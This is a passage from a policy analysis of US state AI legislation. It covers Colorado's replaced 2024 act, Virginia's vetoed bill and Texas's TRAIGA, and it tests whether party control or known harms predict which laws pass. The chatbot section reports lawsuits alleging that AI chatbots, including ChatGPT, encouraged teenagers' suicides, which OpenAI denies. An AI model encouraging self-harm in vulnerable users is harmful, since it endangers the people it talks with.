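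Democrat Abigail Spanberger took office in January 2026, and her party had enlarged its majority in the House of Delegates from 51 seats to 64. Virginia apparently still did not enact a similar law in its 2026 regular session, which suggests that Youngkin's party was not the only obstacle. In May, after the session ended, Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun that Colorado was "still the only state in the country to pass this legislation".

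His remark does not show whether Virginia's sponsors tried again and failed or chose not to try. One short session is also limited evidence, and it came just after the December 2025 order, while Colorado was rewriting the model for such laws. Still, a Democratic governor and larger Democratic majorities were not enough to revive the broad approach quickly. Connecticut's SB 2 had failed under a Democratic trifecta the year before.

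### One hiring tool under four laws

Suppose an employer uses software to score job applications. It passes 30% of applicants under 40 but only 15% of those 40 or over. Nobody programmed it to consider age, but it learned from past hires to favour recent graduation dates.

| | Does the unintended pattern break this law? | What must the employer do? | What can a rejected applicant get? |
|---|---|---|---|
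| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Yes, if the impact is unlawful and the employer did not take reasonable care | Manage risks, assess the tool yearly, report discrimination | Main reasons, data correction, an appeal |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No, though other discrimination law still applies | Give notice and keep records for three years | A description of the tool's role, data correction, human review |
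| Texas's TRAIGA | No, without intent to discriminate | Nothing specific to hiring tools | No new rights |
| Virginia's HB 2094 (vetoed) | Possibly, if the tool and the applicant fall within its definitions | Manage risks and assess the tool | Main reasons, data correction, an appeal |

Only the 2024 Colorado act would clearly have made the employer look for the pattern. A yearly assessment that compared pass rates by age would have found it, and the employer would then have had to fix it or show that the graduation date was a legitimate requirement. Virginia's bill might have done the same, but it applied only where the software's output was the main basis for a decision. It also defined consumers to exclude people acting in an employment context, and lawyers could have argued over whether that excluded job applicants.

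Colorado's new law helps applicants one at a time. The right to correct data is useless here because the graduation date is accurate and the law does not require companies to correct scores. Human review is more promising because the reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and cannot simply defer to the software. A 55-year-old might get an interview that way, but the employer would still have no duty under this law to check whether the software was rejecting other people of the same age.

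Existing discrimination law fills only part of the gap. Federal law forbids age discrimination in hiring, but two federal appeals courts have held that outside applicants cannot sue over unintended effects on older people. In April 2025 Trump also told federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing rules against unintended discrimination. Applicants must therefore rely more on private lawsuits and state agencies, which they will turn to only if they suspect that the software treated them unfairly.

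### The evidence of discrimination

Legislators had reason to think hiring software could discriminate. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle federal allegations that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men 60 or over. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools had disadvantaged him and other older applicants. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

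Both cases are imperfect evidence that a broad new law is needed. iTutorGroup's alleged conduct was deliberate, so a narrower law like TRAIGA could cover it. Mobley's case is much closer to the hiring example, but he brought it under existing law, so opponents can argue that the courts can already handle the problem.

Colorado's sponsors also relied on experience of discrimination by people. At the signing of the 2026 law, Senate President James Coleman said he applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then got the same job two weeks later as James. His story, as reported in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), does not mention software. It is a good reason to worry about systems that learn from past hiring decisions, but not evidence that a particular system has discriminated.

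The Justice Department raised this weakness in its complaint, which found "no evidence of past intentional discrimination" by AI developers or deployers, according to Rocky Mountain Voice. The argument is an incomplete objection to the 2024 act, because the act was mainly meant to catch unintentional discrimination. Such discrimination is hard to detect without comparing results across many people, and rejected applicants don't have that data, which is held by the employer or its software supplier. The yearly assessments would have produced some of the missing evidence, but Colorado repealed the requirement before companies had to complete any.

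The costs of Colorado's law were much easier to see than the harms it was meant to prevent. Businesses could estimate what they would spend on assessments and lawyers, and they had two years to press their case before the act took effect. Most of the people it would have protected could not know they had been affected. By contrast, deepfakes had identifiable victims, and the families of teenagers who died could testify for chatbot laws. Supporters of Colorado's law had a well-founded fear but few confirmed cases. That was enough to pass a broad law in 2024, but not to keep it once businesses and the governor wanted it changed.

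## Across all fifty states, does party control or harm predict which laws pass?

California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas are a small sample, and each had its own governor, sponsors and lobbyists. Several research teams have compared bills across the country and found that party affects how legislators vote more clearly than it affects which states pass laws. The effect of harms is harder to test because nobody seems to have matched state laws to a count of AI incidents. The next best evidence comes from comparing subjects with known victims, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes, to subjects with no known victims.

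### Votes before ChatGPT

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) collected 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. They tested whether 15 factors, including unemployment, party control and laws in neighbouring states, were related to passing an AI law.

States with a Democratic trifecta were more likely to pass an AI law, but the result was weak enough that chance alone could produce it up to one time in ten. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and Donald Trump's share of the vote showed no clear relationship. Higher unemployment and inflation were more strongly linked to not passing a law. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. Inflation is poor evidence for this because the study used the national rate, which cannot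 explain why one state acted and another did not in the same year. Fifteen factors is also a lot to test with 27 laws.

Party mattered more once a bill reached a vote. Parinandi and colleagues used 32 roll calls on final passage to estimate that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting for a consumer-protection bill and a Republican had an 84% chance, so most Republicans still voted yes. On other AI bills, which mostly promoted economic development, the researchers found no clear difference between the parties. AI votes also became more partisan over time, and by 2022 they divided the parties more than the average vote on other subjects.

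In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied what makes AI bills partisan. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, and none came from California or Texas.

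They also traced four cases of enacted regulation, including Illinois's laws on AI in hiring. In 2019 Illinois legislators required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The bill went through its House committee without debate or witnesses and passed with support from both parties. In 2021 legislators added that employers who rely only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. This time a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no, although a Republican representative, Keith Wheeler, argued that reporting basic data was a minimal burden.

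Democrats controlled Illinois in both years and both bills were about hiring, so neither party control nor subject explains the drop in Republican support. The 2021 bill addressed racial bias instead of privacy and required reporting instead of notice. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this case which one reduced Republican support.

Party control alone explains little of why Idaho's Republicans voted unanimously in 2019 to regulate the software that courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Representative Greg Chaney's original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. He dropped that requirement after other legislators disputed that the software was biased, but he kept public access to its data and documents. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill because the software threatened its members' business. Harm also played a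 part, because some sceptical legislators became interested after hearing about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions.

Both studies end in 2022, before the current wave of laws. Parinandi called his study "already dated" in an interview with Grossmann (*Making AI policy*, 2025).

### Party control since ChatGPT

By 1 July 2026, about 61% of Republican trifectas and 69% of Democratic ones had passed at least one AI law that year, according to Babwah Brennen. Brookings' *In 2026 governor races local issues rival national trend* (2026) lists 23 Republican trifectas, 16 Democratic ones and 11 states with divided government. The percentages therefore work out to 14 Republican states and 11 Democratic ones. If two more Republican states had passed an AI law, the Republican percentage would have been slightly higher than the Democratic one.

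Legislative calendars may explain the whole gap. Texas, Montana and North Dakota, all Republican trifectas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*). If none of the three passed an AI law in a special session, excluding them raises the Republican share to 14 of 20, or 70%.

Divided government may matter more than which party governs. Babwah Brennen counts 29 states with new AI laws. If he classifies states as Brookings does, only 4 of the 11 divided states had passed one. This evidence is suggestive at best, since Nevada had no regular session and other divided states, such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, legislate all year.

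Passing a single AI law is also a low bar, since 46 states did so in 2025. Counting laws instead of states gives much the same answer. Of the 219 AI bills that became law by August 2025, 136 (62%) came from states Trump won in 2024, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). He won 31 of the 50 states, also 62%.

Sponsorship looks more partisan. Only 31% of the AI laws passed in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, almost the same share as in 2025, and just 7% had primary sponsors from both. But sponsorship doesn't show who voted for a bill. Illinois's SB 315, for example, had a Democratic Senate sponsor and passed almost unanimously.

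Two larger studies help explain how a bill can be led by one party and still need the other's support. Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, analysed more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that bills did better when they had more co-sponsors and when their sponsors were on the same political side as the legislature and the governor. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, studied 1,419 bills from 2017 to 2026 in two stages. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a bill getting a floor vote, while alignment between the parties was the decisive factor in whether it became law.

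The majority party therefore has an advantage in passing its bills, but party-line bills do badly. The drafting explanation fits this pattern as well as the party explanation does, because sponsors often narrow a bill to win over the minority.

Democratic states propose more AI laws. New York, New Jersey and California introduced the most AI bills from 2020 to 2025, but Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most, with 43 laws between them, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The UC Davis researchers' preliminary results also show that a state is more likely to pass AI laws if its neighbours have. Parinandi and colleagues found no such effect in the earlier period, when there were far fewer laws to copy.

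In the Brookings study *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of wealth, education, business conditions and party that went with a bill's success or failure. The strongest pattern they found for bills that had not passed was a weak environment for entrepreneurs, not control by either party. But most of the 386 bills were still pending, they say they are speculating about causes, and they did not test harm as a condition.

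### Chatbots and the teenagers who died

Companion chatbots are the best test of the harms explanation because the injuries are specific and have known dates. Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot, died in Florida in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Hayden cites both cases.

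New York passed its companion chatbot law in May 2025, seven months after Garcia's lawsuit. California followed in October, after Garcia campaigned for its bill. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic trifectas (38%) and eight Republican ones (35%) passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions* described protecting children as the primary goal of these bills.

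The harms explanation predicts this timing and this spread across both parties. Most of the 2026 laws build on New York's and California's, so legislators had both a reason to act and a text to copy. The duties on companies were also not very heavy.

The details of bills varied with party support. Bills with Republican support were more likely to include more parental oversight and strong age verification, which requires companies to check users' ages. Republicans had these ideas before they applied them to chatbots. Brennen and colleagues listed children's online safety as a priority of Republican-led states in 2025, when states were passing age checks for app stores, social media and adult websites.

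Washington and Tennessee also disagreed about how much to do, though the same deaths were known in both states. Washington adopted rules like California's, while Tennessee's SB 1700 only commissioned a study of chatbot regulation, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a startup advocacy group.

### Do bills with known victims pass more often?

If injuries drive lawmaking, bills about injuries should pass more often than other AI bills. Deepfake bills do pass more often. In 2025 states passed 68 of 301 deepfake bills, most or all of them about sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). Chatbot bills have not passed noticeably more often than average. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, while Babwah Brennen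 counts 14 chatbot laws by 1 July.

| Subject | Bills | Laws | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, 2025 | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| Government use of AI, 2025 | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| Health care, 2025 | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| Chatbots, 2026 to 1 July | about 126 | 14 | 11% |
| All AI bills, 2025 | 1,080 | fewer than 119 | under 11% |

The chatbot figure is a minimum. Jones reports that California has since enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, and some states had more than one chatbot bill but needed to pass only one. Still, the figure suggests that the teenagers' deaths did more to get bills introduced than to get them passed.

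The harms explanation fits bills on government use of AI poorly. Few of these bills had well-known victims, yet they passed almost as often as deepfake bills. Neither kind of law costs most AI companies much. Sexual deepfake laws mainly punish the people who make or share the images, and rules for state agencies apply to the state. Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nudes is an exception, and xAI sued over it.

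*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, supports the same conclusion. It compares public concern about AI measures with what governments adopted. Governments adopted bans on deepfakes and AI-voiced scam calls, which scored high on public concern and low on cost to industry. A federal safety directive and a comprehensive federal AI law scored equally on public concern, but only the directive, which cost industry less, became policy. These are a few hand-scored examples, and public concern differs from injury because people can worry about things that have not happened.

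A proper test would compare states before and after incidents and control for the cost of each bill. No published study appears to have done this.

### Republican bills that stalled

The harms explanation should have worked best in Florida, where Setzer lived. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted AI legislation and promoted limits on AI's use of people's names and images without their consent. Another Republican proposal, HB 1395, would have required parental consent before minors could use certain chatbots. Near the end of the regular session in March 2026, it had been stuck in committee for almost two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026).

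The main obstacle was the Republican House Speaker, Daniel Perez, who said he would rather let federal regulators take the lead. White House officials also said the rules should come from Washington, though they supported protecting children and banning deepfakes. Perez and DeSantis had clashed over other matters since 2025, so deference to Trump may not be the only reason the bills stalled.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286, which would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leadership that it opposed the bill outright. The session ended on 6 March without the bill passing. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he supported a federal standard but that "silencing states is not the answer", and he expected to try again in 2027.

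These two states offer the best evidence that signals from national leaders matter. Republicans controlled both states and sponsored the bills, and both states had a child-safety measure of the kind the December 2025 order said federal law should leave alone. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that governors and speakers were being intimidated because they occupy a "choke point". Roll calls would not show this kind of party influence.

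Republicans in some other states still regulated AI. Indiana's Republican governor signed limits on automated processing of health claims, Iowa restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Nebraska regulated AI-driven pricing. Giovanni Capriglione, the sponsor of Texas's TRAIGA, told Bloomberg Government that the parties differ over whether to regulate what AI "could theoretically do" or specific uses that nobody wants. Fiefia's safety plans were closer to the first kind. But Capriglione's distinction does not explain what happened in Florida, because parental consent for chatbots was a narrow measure.

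### Did the December 2025 order change what states did?

The number of states passing AI laws fell from 39 by July 2025 to 29 by July 2026. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed. Texas, Montana and Nevada passed AI laws in 2025 but had no regular session in 2026, which explains some of the fall. North Dakota had no regular session either, so missing sessions could account for up to four of the ten-state drop. Babwah Brennen and colleagues had also expected election-year campaigning and shorter sessions to slow legislatures.

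The order threatened to withhold broadband money, but states with more to lose were not clearly less likely to pass AI laws. States that had passed new AI laws by July had an average of $742 million in federal broadband funding, compared with $921 million for the others. The gap shrinks if California, which had not yet acted, is counted among the states with new laws. Texas, which has the largest allocation of any state, probably explains much of what remains.

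The order also did not stop legislators from proposing AI laws. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and that Republicans had introduced some of them.

The order may have changed what states legislated about. It exempted child safety and data centres from its restrictions. Chatbots became the most active subject, and states moved from subsidising data centres to controlling them. Oklahoma required electricity companies to make large users cover the costs they cause, and Idaho restricted where data centres could buy water. Before the order, Brennen and colleagues had found "deepening partisanship" in 2025 and predicted that the parties would move further apart. But by mid-2026 both parties were passing laws on more of the same subjects.

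But both shifts had other causes. The chatbot lawsuits came before the order, as did New Hampshire's law on chatbots and children, which a Republican trifecta passed in 2025. Public concern about data centres was already growing. The decline of broad laws on algorithmic discrimination also began earlier, since the dozens of comprehensive bills introduced in 2025 all failed.

It is more plausible that the order affected frontier safety laws, which it did not exempt and which no Republican trifecta has passed. But few Democratic states acted either. Illinois was the only new state to pass a full frontier law in 2026, and Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections. A fairer comparison will be possible in 2027, when Texas, Montana, North Dakota and Nevada are back in regular session, as they were in 2025.
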